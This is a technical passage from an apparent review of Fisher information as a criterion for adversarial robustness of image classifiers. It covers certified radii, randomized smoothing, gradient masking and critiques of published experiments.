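d_FR ≤ ∫₀¹ √(δᵀF(x+aδ)δ) da.

For the reported class to change from A to B, the path has to pass through a point where p_A = p_B. On the sphere, such points lie on a plane through the centre, and the angle from the starting vector to this plane is arcsin((√p_A − √p_B)/√2). Now suppose that the largest eigenvalue of F is at most Λ throughout a ball around x. The integral is then at most √Λ‖δ‖₂, so no perturbation inside the ball can change the answer if

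‖δ‖₂ < (2/√Λ) arcsin((√p_A − √p_B)/√2),

where B is the runner-up. With two classes, the right-hand side simplifies to (2/√Λ)(arcsin√p − π/4), with p = p_A.

This certificate holds in the saturation example, though it becomes weaker as the classifier becomes steeper. The largest Fisher information at any input is k²/4, so Λ = k²/4, and the certified distances are 0.96, 0.87, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.16 for k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. All are below the true distance of 1.

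Picot and colleagues' formulas show the same difference between measuring sensitivity at a point and over a region. Their first-order approximation of the Fisher–Rao distance multiplies the change in the logit by a weight that is close to zero for confident inputs. They also prove that the true distance is at most half the change in the logit. For k = 10 and a step of 2 across the boundary, the approximation is 0.13, the true distance is 3.1 and the upper bound is 10.

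For training, they replace the KL divergence in TRADES with d_FR², evaluated at a perturbation found by PGD. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.5% to 51.5%, while clean accuracy stayed near 86%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because their penalty was also about four times as heavy for small changes. They multiplied d_FR² by 12 and the KL divergence by 6, and the KL divergence is about ½d_FR² when changes are small.

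### When a quadratic approximation is justified

The quadratic formula is exact at every distance for the linear feature T = AX + N, because log p(t|x) is quadratic in x and so has zero third derivatives.

Even when F is constant, the quadratic formula for KL divergence can be inaccurate for finite perturbations. Suppose a two-class feature has p(x) = ½(1 + sin x) for x between −π/2 and π/2. Its Fisher information is 1 at every input in this range. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1.5 gives a Fisher–Rao distance of 1.5, matching the path integral, but a KL divergence of 2.65, more than twice the 1.125 from the quadratic formula.

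Statisticians have to justify similar approximations when they estimate parameters. In *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first prove that the estimated distribution is close to the true one in Hellinger distance. They then replace the squared distance with a quadratic form weighted by Fisher information. They also limit the growth of the score and of the second derivatives, and they require the allowed parameters to include the whole line segment between the true value and any other allowed value. Their parameters belong to the model, not the input, but the order of their argument is useful for robustness too. In estimation, more data brings the two distributions together. An adversarial perturbation has no equivalent, so a limit on F along the path has to keep the distributions close.

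### A certified radius from Gaussian noise

Finding Λ for an ordinary network is difficult, but added noise supplies it at once. Suppose a two-class classifier sees x + σN instead of x, as in randomized smoothing, and let p be the probability of its more frequent answer. The noise keeps λ_max at or below 1/σ² at every input, whatever the network does, so Λ = 1/σ² and the more frequent answer stays the same for all perturbations with

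‖δ‖₂ < 2σ(arcsin√p − π/4).

This radius is 0.93σ at p = 0.9 and 1.37σ at p = 0.99. It is a finite guarantee derived from Fisher information without a Taylor expansion. The smoothing radius of Cohen and colleagues is larger, at 1.28σ and 2.33σ for the same values of p.

*GSmooth* (2022) provides a way to see where the difference comes from. It obtains a certified radius by integrating 1/B(p) between ½ and the current probability, where B(p) is an upper bound on the gradient of the probability when its value is p. Fisher information gives such a bound. The inequality behind it appears in a more general form in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025), which uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to limit how fast an average can change along a path. Applied to the indicator of a class minus its probability, the argument gives

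B(p) = √(p(1 − p))/σ,

and the integral is the arcsine radius. Cohen and colleagues' radius corresponds to the gradient of a linear base classifier, which is the steepest possible under Gaussian noise. At p = 0.5 the two bounds are 0.50/σ and 0.40/σ, and at p = 0.99 they are 0.099/σ and 0.027/σ.

The loss occurs because 1/σ² is the Fisher information of the whole noisy input, and a label keeps only part of that information, as the sign of x + N did in the earlier example. The arcsine radius is the largest that the limit on F alone can guarantee, because the classifier p(x) = ½(1 + sin(x/σ)) has Fisher information of exactly 1/σ² and reaches its boundary at that radius. But no base classifier can produce this curve from an input with Gaussian noise, because the curve is too steep at the boundary.

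Earlier certificates for smoothing had the same weakness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports that the first bounds, based on differential privacy, were valid but loose. Li and colleagues then tightened them with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues found the optimal radius by treating certification as a hypothesis test, and Salman and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz property of the smoothed classifier. The table compares four radii for two classes, in units of σ.

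| Method | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Limit as p approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information along the path | 0.93 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| Hellinger distance between the noisy inputs | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Rényi divergence | 1.03 | 1.91 | None |
| Hypothesis test (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.28 | 2.33 | None |

The second row uses the exact Hellinger distance between two normal distributions whose means are δ apart, instead of the integral. Its values are barely larger than those in the first row, so the integral accounts for little of the loss. The limit of 1.57σ still matters at realistic perturbation sizes. To cover every perturbation of length 1.74, the arcsine certificate needs σ to be at least 1.11, even if p is almost 1. The smoothing certificate needs a σ of only 0.75 at p = 0.99, so the noise hides less of the image.

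Zhang and colleagues also relate the smoothing radius to Fisher information, but they get the direction of the relationship wrong. They state that the expected radius is at most (√(2π)/4)σ²√λ_max, which would mean that a less sensitive network has a smaller radius. But a network that gives the same answer for every input has λ_max = 0, so their bound is zero, even though smoothing can certify the network at any distance. Their proof mistakenly treats p_B in the smoothing formula as the probability of the original class at x + δ, when it is the probability of the runner-up class at x.

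The saturation example therefore shows a problem with measuring Fisher information at a single point, which an upper bound over a region avoids. Without added noise, such a bound usually comes from a Lipschitz constant L of the logits, which gives Λ = L²/2. But L also gives a Lipschitz certificate directly, and with two classes this always certifies at least as large a radius. At p = 0.9, the certified radius is 1.31/L from the Fisher bound and 1.55/L from the Lipschitz certificate. At p = 0.99, the radii are 1.94/L and 3.25/L.

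## Averages and worst cases, distributions and decisions

Robust accuracy and Φ(T|X) are both averages over inputs, but they treat perturbations of each input differently. They also differ in what has to stay the same, which is the distribution of a feature for Φ(T|X) and the final answer for robust accuracy.

### Where the maximum goes

Robust accuracy, like robust risk, takes the worst case over perturbations of each input and then averages over inputs, so the adversary sees each input before choosing how to perturb it. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) uses the same order.

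If the maximum were outside the average, the adversary would have to use the same δ for every input. Pensia and colleagues cite experiments that found such "universal" perturbations. A universal adversary can never do more damage than one who adapts to each input, and often does much less. Suppose an input is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.5, its label is its sign, and ε = 1. If the classifier reports the sign of what it receives, an adversary who sees the input before choosing δ can make it wrong every time, but any single δ makes it wrong at most half the time.

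For the largest eigenvalue too, it matters whether we average before or after computing it. Suppose half the inputs are sensitive only along the first axis and half only along the second, with λ_max = 1 at every input. The average of λ_max is 1, but the average Fisher matrix has ½ in both diagonal entries, so its largest eigenvalue is ½. Φ(T|X) is 1 in either order because the trace is a sum.

A compromise between the average and the maximum is to ignore a small share of the perturbations. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), the perturbation δ is random, for example uniform over the allowed set, and an input counts as a failure only if δ leads to a wrong answer with probability greater than ρ. The table compares the criteria.

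| Criterion | Over inputs | Over perturbations | What should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Fisher information | Average | Sum over directions, infinitesimal | Feature distribution |
| Average largest eigenvalue | Average | Maximum over directions, infinitesimal | Feature distribution |
| TRADES penalty | Average | Maximum within ε | Output probabilities |
| Robust risk with cross-entropy | Average | Maximum within ε | Loss on the correct label |
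| Probabilistic robustness | Average | All but a share ρ within ε | Correct answer |
| Robust accuracy | Average | Maximum within ε | Correct answer |
| Lipschitz constant | Maximum | Maximum at any distance | Logits |

### The claimed identity with adversarial training

Pensia and colleagues argue that penalising Φ(T|X) makes features robust to arbitrary Euclidean perturbations on average, and they call this "identical to the objective of adversarial training". The remark appears in both the 2019 and journal versions of their paper.

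They are right that both objectives average over inputs. The rest of the claim relies on Lemma 7, which in its corrected form gives only an upper bound. Taking the maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε at each input and then averaging gives

E[max KL] ≤ ½ε²Φ(T|X) + a remainder smaller than order ε².

When ε is small, a low Φ(T|X) limits how far an adversary can change the feature's distribution, on average over inputs. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the correct label. That loss rises in proportion to ε, while the divergence between the original and perturbed feature distributions rises in proportion to ε².

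For the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2, at an input where the correct class has probability 0.9, the worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.022, 12 times the quadratic term of 0.0018. At ε = 0.01, the increase is 0.0020, 112 times the quadratic term. A Fisher penalty with a suitable β could match the increase in loss at one value of ε, but the same β would be wrong at another.

Even at a fixed ε, no single β works for all inputs, because Φ(x) does not depend on the correct label. For the same feature, Φ(x) is 0.04 whether the correct class has probability 0.99 or 0.01. The score of the correct label has length 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second, so a small perturbation raises the loss about a hundred times as much when the classifier is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

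TRADES is closer to the Fisher penalty, because its second term also compares distributions and ignores the correct label. With two classes and a small Euclidean budget, that term adds about as much to the loss as a Fisher penalty on the output label with β = ½κε². Pensia and colleagues say TRADES uses a different regulariser, but their claim of identity fits TRADES better than it fits the method of Mądry and colleagues.

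### Rare inputs

An average can conceal a small group of very sensitive inputs. Suppose Φ(x) is 0.01 for 99% of inputs and 100 for the other 1%. Then

Φ(T|X) = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.01,

which is the same as for a feature with Φ(x) = 1.01 at every input.

The two features have the same Φ(T|X), but which is more robust depends on the budget ε. By the argument behind Lemma 8, the margin falls by at most ε√Φ(x), apart from the remainder. Suppose every input has a margin of 0.5 and the remainder is negligible. At ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees a positive margin for every input of the uniform feature but only 99% of inputs of the uneven one. At ε = 1, it guarantees this for none of the inputs of the uniform feature but 99% of inputs of the uneven one.

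The average does limit how common such inputs can be. By Markov's inequality, if Φ(T|X) is 1.01, at most 1.01% of inputs can have Φ(x) ≥ 100. But this bound requires the true average, which is hard to estimate when a few inputs contribute most of it. In the uneven example, the rare group contributes 99% of the total. A random test set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of missing that group, in which case the estimate is 0.01, about a hundred times too low.

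Robust accuracy is less sensitive to extreme values, because each input counts as either a success or a failure. But a model with 99% robust accuracy can still fail on every image of some rare type. If rare inputs matter, it is better to look at the whole distribution of Φ(x) or at robust accuracy within each group.

### Gaps in the data

Φ(T|X) gives no weight to regions without data, but an adversary can move an input there. Suppose the input is a single number, between −1.1 and −0.9 for one class and between 0.9 and 1.1 for the other, and both classes are equally common. Let the feature be T = g(x) + N, where g is −2 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 2 at x = 0.6, then stays at 2. The classifier reports the more frequent sign of T.

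The slope of g is zero wherever there are data, so Φ(T|X) = 0. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the slope is 40 and Φ(x) is 1,600. The reported class changes at x = 0.55, so an adversary can change the answer at x = 0.9 by moving the input slightly more than 0.35. T = 2x + N has a higher Φ(T|X) of 4, but its boundary is at 0, so changing the answer on any input in the data takes a perturbation of at least 0.9.

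A single draw of either feature has the correct sign about 98% of the time, so the two are almost equally useful for prediction. Penalising Φ(T|X) therefore favours the step function, which is the less robust feature. Rounding the corners of g to make it smooth would hardly change this. Lemma 8 gives no useful guarantee because the steep slope inside the gap makes its remainder large.

Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 would detect the problem because it evaluates the loss at points such as 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A Fisher penalty can also detect it if Φ is averaged over perturbed inputs instead of the data alone. With perturbations drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, the average is 25 for the step function and still 4 for the linear feature.

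The step function also shows that probabilistic robustness can overlook inputs that an adversary can exploit. With a budget of 0.4, an adversary can change the answer for every input between 0.9 and 0.95, which is 12.5% of the data, so robust accuracy is 87.5%. But at x = 0.9, only 6.25% of the allowed perturbations cross the boundary. With ρ = 0.05, only inputs between 0.9 and 0.91 count as failures, and the score rises to 97.5%.

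*Probabilistically Robust Learning* argues that protecting against every perturbation makes classifiers overly cautious, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for protecting against most perturbations instead. That approach makes sense if the disturbances are random, but it is weak protection against an adversary, who will look for the perturbations it doesn't cover.

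### Features and decisions

A feature can be very sensitive in a component that the classifier never uses. Let T₁ = X₁ + N₁ and T₂ = 100X₂ + N₂, and let the classifier report the sign of T₁. The feature has Φ(x) = 1 + 10,000 = 10,001, but changing X₂ has no effect on the reported sign, whose Fisher information is at most 0.64.

A low Φ(T|X) is therefore not necessary for robust decisions. This is consistent with the inequality Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(T|X), which allows Φ(Ŷ|X) to be low when Φ(T|X) is high. Pensia and colleagues prove that adding a component independent of the input, the label and the rest of the feature leaves Φ(T|X) unchanged. But T₂ depends on the input, so it contributes fully to Φ(T|X) even though the classifier ignores it.

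The problem is less serious in training than in evaluation. The robust bottleneck would remove T₂ if X₂ did not help to predict the label, because that would lower the penalty without making predictions worse. But in an existing network, Φ(T|X) at an intermediate layer may be high because of features that later layers discard.

Measuring the output probabilities instead of a feature solves only part of this problem. Suppose a classifier chooses between a cat and two breeds of dog, and given a single input x, its logits are log 8 for the cat, sin(20x) for one breed and −sin(20x) for the other. At x = 0, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Φ(x) is 80. But the dogs' logits never exceed 1, while the cat's is always 2.08, so the classifier always answers "cat". The high Fisher information comes entirely from probability moving between the two unlikely breeds.

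Low Fisher information doesn't guarantee a stable decision either, even without saturation. If a two-class classifier gives the first class probability 0.5 + 0.01x, then Φ(x) is only 0.0004 at x = 0. Yet an input at x = 0.05 changes class when x falls by slightly more than 0.05.

Whether the distribution or the decision matters more depends on how people use the output. Suppose a clinic sends a scan to a doctor whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. A perturbation that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but the clinic now sends the scan to a doctor. Ordinary robust accuracy would not capture this change, although one could define a version for the clinic's rule.

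### Two Gaussian classes

Pensia and colleagues support their claim with an example in which the Fisher penalty and a worst-case criterion lead to the same family of classifiers. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means μ = (1, 1) and −μ = (−1, −1). Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal entries give the first input a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 0.2. The second input predicts the class more reliably, but a classifier that relies on it almost alone is easy for an adversary to fool.

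For the Fisher penalty, the feature is T = wᵀX + N and Φ(T|X) = ‖w‖₂². Pensia and colleagues show that the error in predicting the label depends only on

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw + 1),

and they find numerically that it falls as this ratio rises. They maximise the ratio by a grid search, subject to a limit on ‖w‖₂, but there is also an exact solution. Scaling up w reduces the effect of the noise, so the best w has the largest length allowed. Write λ = 1/‖w‖₂² for that length. The 1 in the denominator then equals λwᵀw, and the ratio becomes

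(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀ(Σ + λI)w).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. The constant λ is simply 1/Φ(T|X).

For the worst-case criterion, the classifier reports the sign of wᵀx, and an adversary with a Euclidean budget can move wᵀx towards the boundary by up to ε‖w‖₂. Robust accuracy is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable is below

(wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw).

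This ratio does not depend on the length of w, so one can fix wᵀΣw = 1 and maximise the numerator. At the maximum, for some constant ν,

μ − εw/‖w‖₂ = νΣw.

Moving the term in ε to the other side shows that w is again proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, now with λ = ε/(ν‖w‖₂). To find λ, rescale w so that it equals (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ exactly, which makes ν = 1. Then

ε = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖₂.

Dan and colleagues restate a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues which implies that no nonlinear classifier does better on this problem.

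In the table, the angle is between w and the first axis. The last column is for the classifier that is best without an adversary.

| ε | λ | Φ(T\|X) | Best angle | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | 84° | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 80° | 98.9% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 63° | 96.3% | 67.6% | 58.0% |
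| 1.1 | 2.79 | 0.36 | 58° | 95.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

As ε grows, the best classifier relies less on the second input. The angle approaches 45° as ε approaches √2, the distance from each class centre to the origin. For larger ε, the adversary can move both class centres to the origin, so no classifier has robust accuracy above 50%.

The criteria agree in this example because it lacks the main causes of disagreement. F(x) is the same at every input, so there are no rare sensitive inputs or steep gaps. It has rank one, so its trace equals its largest eigenvalue. The KL divergence is exactly quadratic, and the classifier uses the whole feature. Deep networks generally lack these properties, so the agreement is little evidence that the criteria would select the same network.

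Even in this example, only the worst-case criterion links λ to a stated budget. Suppose the class centres move to (2, 2) and (−2, −2) while the variances stay the same. Limiting Φ(T|X) to 0.61 still gives an angle of 63°, but this is now the best angle for ε = 2 instead of ε = 1. A designer who knows only the Fisher limit cannot tell which budget the classifier is best for.

The difference between features and decisions also affects accuracy. Pensia and colleagues report that accuracy tends to 50% as the limit on ‖w‖₂ approaches zero, which is true of a classifier that uses one noisy draw of T. But a classifier that reports the most frequent sign over many draws depends only on the direction of w, and its clean accuracy falls only to 91%. At the 63° angle with Φ(T|X) = 0.61, one draw gives the correct class 82% of the time, and the most frequent sign does so 96% of the time.

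Their printed formula for robust accuracy also mistakenly uses ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, even though the text specifies a Euclidean budget for the adversary. The error appears in equation (17) of the 2019 version and equation (10) of the journal version. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the same term for an adversary with a maximum-norm budget, for which it is correct.

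The mistake would matter if Pensia and colleagues had used the printed formula in their simulation. When both weights are positive, ‖w‖₁ = w₁ + w₂ = wᵀμ, so the numerator becomes (1 − ε)wᵀμ, and the best angle would stay at 84° for every ε below 1. But they report that the best angle falls as ε rises, which matches the Euclidean formula. The error is therefore probably only in the printed formula.

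With a maximum-norm budget, the Fisher penalty can give the same result for an easy problem and an impossible one, even in a linear Gaussian setting. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in which every input has variance 1 and the class centres are at distance 6 from the origin. In one, the centre has 6/√d in every coordinate, and in the other it has 6 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher-penalised solution has the same trade-off between accuracy and Φ(T|X) in both, because rotation doesn't change Euclidean length. With d = 3,072 and a maximum-norm budget of 6/√d, or 0.108, the adversary can move the first problem's class centres to the origin, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 50%. Under the same budget, the best classifier for the second problem is wrong on about two in a billion inputs.

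## What experiments show

A Fisher penalty can make a network harder to fool with simple attacks, but the published tests don't establish that low Fisher information protects against strong ones. Some researchers trained a network with the penalty and then attacked it. Others trained networks in other ways, measured λ_max, and tested whether it predicted how often attacks succeeded. Both kinds of test depend on the choice of attack, because small gradients can make an attack fail even when the classifier isn't robust.

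### Gradient masking

Fisher penalties are designed to shrink the gradients of the log-probabilities, so gradient masking is a particular concern. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke published defences by exploiting gradient masking.

A small gradient can still be useful for an attack. The fast gradient sign method and PGD with a maximum-norm budget use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so dividing every entry by a million doesn't change the attack unless rounding turns some entries into zero. The gradient can also be noisy because the network is random, or uninformative close to the input but informative further away.

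The step-shaped feature from the previous section has an uninformative gradient near the input. The feature is flat except between 0.5 and 0.6, and its reported class changes at 0.55. An attack that starts at x = 0.9 never moves because the gradient there is exactly zero. With ε = 0.5, a random starting point between 0.4 and 1.4 falls below 0.6 with probability 0.2, and the attack succeeds from there. At least one of ten random starts therefore succeeds 89% of the time. In an image with thousands of values, the region with a useful gradient can be a far smaller share of the allowed perturbations, and ten starts may all miss it.

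An adapted attack is designed for a particular defence. For a saturated classifier, the natural adaptation is to attack the gap between the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. At distance 1 from its boundary, the logistic feature with slope 20 has a loss gradient of about 0.00000004, but the slope of its logit is still 20. For a random network, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

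Athalye and colleagues also listed three warning signs: one-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, and success does not approach 100% as the perturbation budget grows. The third is a warning because a large enough budget lets the adversary replace the image altogether. Any of these signs means that a defence's reported accuracy is probably too high, but their absence doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

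### Training with a Fisher penalty

Pensia and colleagues tested their penalty on MNIST. They trained a one-layer network and a multilayer network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, using the mutual-information objective and many values of β. They attacked the networks using the fast gradient sign method, with perturbations of at most 0.1 in the maximum norm and ten random starts per image. This attack is weak because it takes only one step from each start.

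| Network | Accuracy under attack with β = 0 | Effect of raising β |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 14.31% | Accuracy under attack rises, clean accuracy falls |
| Multilayer | 2.6% | Accuracy under attack rises, then falls |

These baselines come from the journal version. The plots show accuracy under attack as a multiple of the baseline, and their scales end at about 2.5 for the one-layer network and 10 for the multilayer one. The best accuracies are therefore at most roughly 36% and 26%. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues reported about 89% on MNIST with adversarial training, against stronger attacks with three times the perturbation budget.

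A large relative gain over a very low baseline can also mislead. About 11% of the MNIST test images show the digit 1, so a network that always outputs "1" is about 11% accurate under any attack, more than four times the multilayer baseline of 2.6%. A gain is evidence for the penalty only if accuracy under attack rises well above 11% or clean accuracy stays high.

The experiment does support part of the theory. When Pensia and colleagues trained the one-layer network with a penalty on mutual information instead of Fisher information, they saw no similar improvement. Its best accuracy under attack was 8%, which fits their argument that compression alone doesn't make a feature robust. The size of this difference is harder to interpret, because the best result should have been close to the 14% reached without a penalty. The objective approaches the unpenalised one as the weight on mutual information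 approaches zero. Differences between training runs may account for some of the gap, and repeated runs would show how much.

Each prediction averaged 12 draws of the random feature to give the attacker a steadier gradient, so the attack was partly adapted to the defence. But this reduces the noise only by a factor of about 3.5, and a network can lower its Fisher information by adding noise. If an attacker who averaged 1,000 draws did much better, part of the reported gain would come from noise masking the gradient.

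The multilayer network was less accurate against PGD than against the one-step attack, as expected if the gradients are informative. Pensia and colleagues report that, as β changed, its accuracy relative to the baseline followed the same trend, but they don't give the absolute figures in the text. They conclude that the classifier resists simple attacks and acknowledge that stronger ones could defeat it. Their results are therefore evidence that the penalty makes attacks harder, but not that it provides robustness at a budget of 0.1.

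The budget is also large for a local criterion. It allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2.8, so Lemma 8 could cover all of them only if Φ(T|X) were below about 0.13. The plots show accuracy against β rather than Φ(T|X), so it is unclear whether any network came near that value.

Shen and colleagues tested their reciprocal penalty with LeNet, VGG and ResNet networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They reported fewer successful attacks and little change in clean accuracy. But their penalty doesn't measure sensitivity to the input, so the result provides little evidence about Fisher information.

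Their standard of comparison can also unfairly favour a new network. They propose testing networks on 1,000 perturbed images and preferring the one that misclassifies fewer. In their opening illustration, the original network misclassifies two perturbed digits that the penalised one classifies correctly. The comparison is fair only if the attacker creates new perturbations for each network, because an attack that stops just past the first network's boundary often fails on any other network, including a copy of the first retrained from a different random start. Such a copy, trained without the penalty, would be a useful control.

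Chuah and colleagues tested the related penalty in *ITSA* on a different problem, transfer from synthetic to real images. The two kinds of image differ in lighting, texture and sensor noise, but nobody chooses those differences to cause errors, so better accuracy on real images is no evidence that a model can resist an adversary.

### Training along the leading eigenvector

In a 2026 preprint, Wei and colleagues report the results most favourable to the eigenvalue view. They added copies of the training inputs, perturbed along the leading eigenvector, to the training set and then tested the networks with AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is less likely to make a network look robust, but AutoAttack is the same for every defence and isn't adapted to this one.

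With eigenvector training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.5% for ResNet-18, 71.5% for ResNet-34 and 72.5% for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy was about 83% for all three. For ResNet-50, the best of eight established training methods reached 67.8%, and ordinary adversarial training with PGD reached 62.5%. For ResNet-18, the best of six recent methods reached 68.9%.

These are real gains over the baselines in the same experiments, but all the methods trained with a maximum-norm budget and were tested with a Euclidean one, so the ranking could be different at the budget used in training. The accuracy is also well below the 87.3% that a network in the earlier table of current figures reaches at this Euclidean budget. If some of the baselines trained on perturbed images alone, the mixture of clean and perturbed images could account for part of the improvement.

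A second method in the same preprint helps separate the effect of the eigenvector from the rest of the training procedure. It generates perturbations in several steps by maximising the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence, without computing F(x), and it also trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. The table compares both methods with four others on ResNet-18. MIFGSM and PIFGSM are multi-step variants of the fast gradient sign method.

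| Training method | Clean accuracy | Median λ_max | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.9% | 0.144 | 62.4% |
| MIFGSM | 81.9% | 0.226 | 64.1% |
| PIFGSM | 82.6% | 0.133 | 64.2% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 0.301 | 64.9% |
| Cross-entropy plus KL | 81.9% | 0.113 | 70.2% |
| Leading eigenvector | 82.7% | 0.029 | 70.5% |

Eigenvector training gives a median λ_max about a quarter of that from the method based on cross-entropy and KL divergence, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.3 percentage points higher. On the full test set of 10,000 images, sampling error alone can produce a difference of this size. The lower λ_max therefore brought no measurable gain in robust accuracy at this budget.

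Across all six methods, the rank correlation between low λ_max and high accuracy is 0.6, but for the four baselines alone it is −0.4. Among these baselines, TRADES has both the highest median λ_max and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, even though its penalty approaches ½ε²λ_max at small budgets. A likely reason for the high λ_max is that TRADES makes the network less confident, which raises λ_max on inputs that would otherwise have probabilities close to 0 or 1.

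The medians also exaggerate the difference in eigenvalues between PGD and eigenvector training. With eigenvector training, λ_max is at most 0.01 for 45% of inputs and more than 0.1 for 44%. The median lies among the remaining 11%, where a small shift in the distribution changes it a lot. The share of inputs at or below 0.1 is 48% with PGD training and 56% with eigenvector training, yet the median with eigenvector training is a fifth as large. Many inputs are thus almost completely insensitive while many others remain sensitive, a pattern that saturation would also produce.

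The eigenvector lost its advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The method based on cross-entropy and KL divergence was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate under AutoAttack on all three ResNets. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the variance of estimating F(x) with so many classes, but their algorithm computes the gradient for every class and sums them exactly, so it has no such sampling variance. The leading eigenvector's direction may be the problem, because with 200 classes it can mostly reflect probability moving between wrong classes.

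They also created adversarial images on separate ResNet-18 networks and tested them on DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Networks trained along the eigenvector still correctly classified 92% to 95% of the images they had originally classified correctly. This was usually one or two percentage points more than networks trained by the other methods, which also stayed at or above 90%. The test is relevant to an adversary who can't access the target network, but it is much easier to pass than a direct attack.

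### Eigenvalues as a robustness score

If λ_max is a good score, networks with lower values should be harder to attack, however they were trained. Zhang and colleagues claim a strong correlation between λ_max and vulnerability to attack in a 2026 preprint that was under review. It shares two authors with the preprint on eigenvector training, so the two preprints aren't fully independent evidence.

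The main comparison covers four CIFAR-10 networks, all apparently trained on adversarial examples from CW, the attack by Carlini and Wagner. The first attack in the table is CW with 20 steps, which sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size and instead balances its length against the attack's success. The second is PGD with 20 steps and a maximum-norm limit of 8/255. Success is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack.

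| Network | Average λ_max | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.5% | 94.8% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report a correlation between λ_max and attack success, but the coefficients calculated from their table are 0.88 for CW and 0.63 for PGD. With only four networks, a coefficient must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither is statistically significant. Most of the correlation for PGD comes from VGG16. Among the other three networks, PGD most often fools the one with the lowest λ_max.

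The attacks may also have run on fewer than the 500 images Zhang and colleagues describe. The success rates in the table's four rows correspond to whole numbers of images out of 84, 66, 74 and 77, respectively. For example, 94.8% is 73 out of 77, and 54.5% is 42 out of 77. This would be an unlikely coincidence if each network had classified several hundred images correctly, so the sample was probably about 100 images per network. In that case, PGD failed on only 2, 8 and 4 images for ViT-B-16, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, respectively, which is too few to rank these networks. The difference between VGG16 and the others is large enough to be real.

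The score tracks attack success less well across datasets. For ResNet18, the average λ_max was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but CW succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to differences in the data. The average λ_max was also lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 (0.51 against 0.82), although CW succeeded more often on Tiny-ImageNet (39% against 30%). Their claim that their scores agree with CW on these two datasets is therefore wrong for the average λ_max.

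The average of 1/λ_max agrees with CW in that comparison and ranks the four networks above in the same order as CW. But it is unstable, as expected of an average dominated by a few tiny eigenvalues. For what appears to be the same kind of CW-trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it is 125 in one table and 186 in another, about 50% higher. The average of λ_max differs by only 6% between the same two tables.

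Zhang and colleagues report strong correlations, between 0.80 and 0.90, between their score and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. They computed this estimate from the gradient at the input, so both quantities measure local sensitivity, and the correlations can't show that either predicts what happens at a finite distance from the input. The preprint contains no AutoAttack results and no certificates, and Zhang and colleagues present their score as a complement to attacks rather than a replacement.

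### Detecting adversarial inputs

Zhao and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect adversarial images. According to Shen and colleagues, when the system detects such an image, it issues a warning and stops processing it. The classifier itself is as easy to fool as before, so the protection depends on the detector.

An adversary who knows that the detector flags large eigenvalues can push the input past the boundary until the eigenvalue falls again. For the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2, an input with p = 0.9 is 1.10 from the boundary. If the attack continues until p = 0.1, the eigenvalue is the same as at the original input.

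In this example, the detector raises the perturbation length needed for a successful attack from 1.10 to 2.20. It therefore protects against an adversary whose budget lies between these values, but not against one with a larger budget. Tests that use only attacks not designed to evade the detector can't reveal this limit, because the detector flags attacks that stop at the boundary, whatever the adversary's budget.

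### The effect of adversarial training on Fisher information

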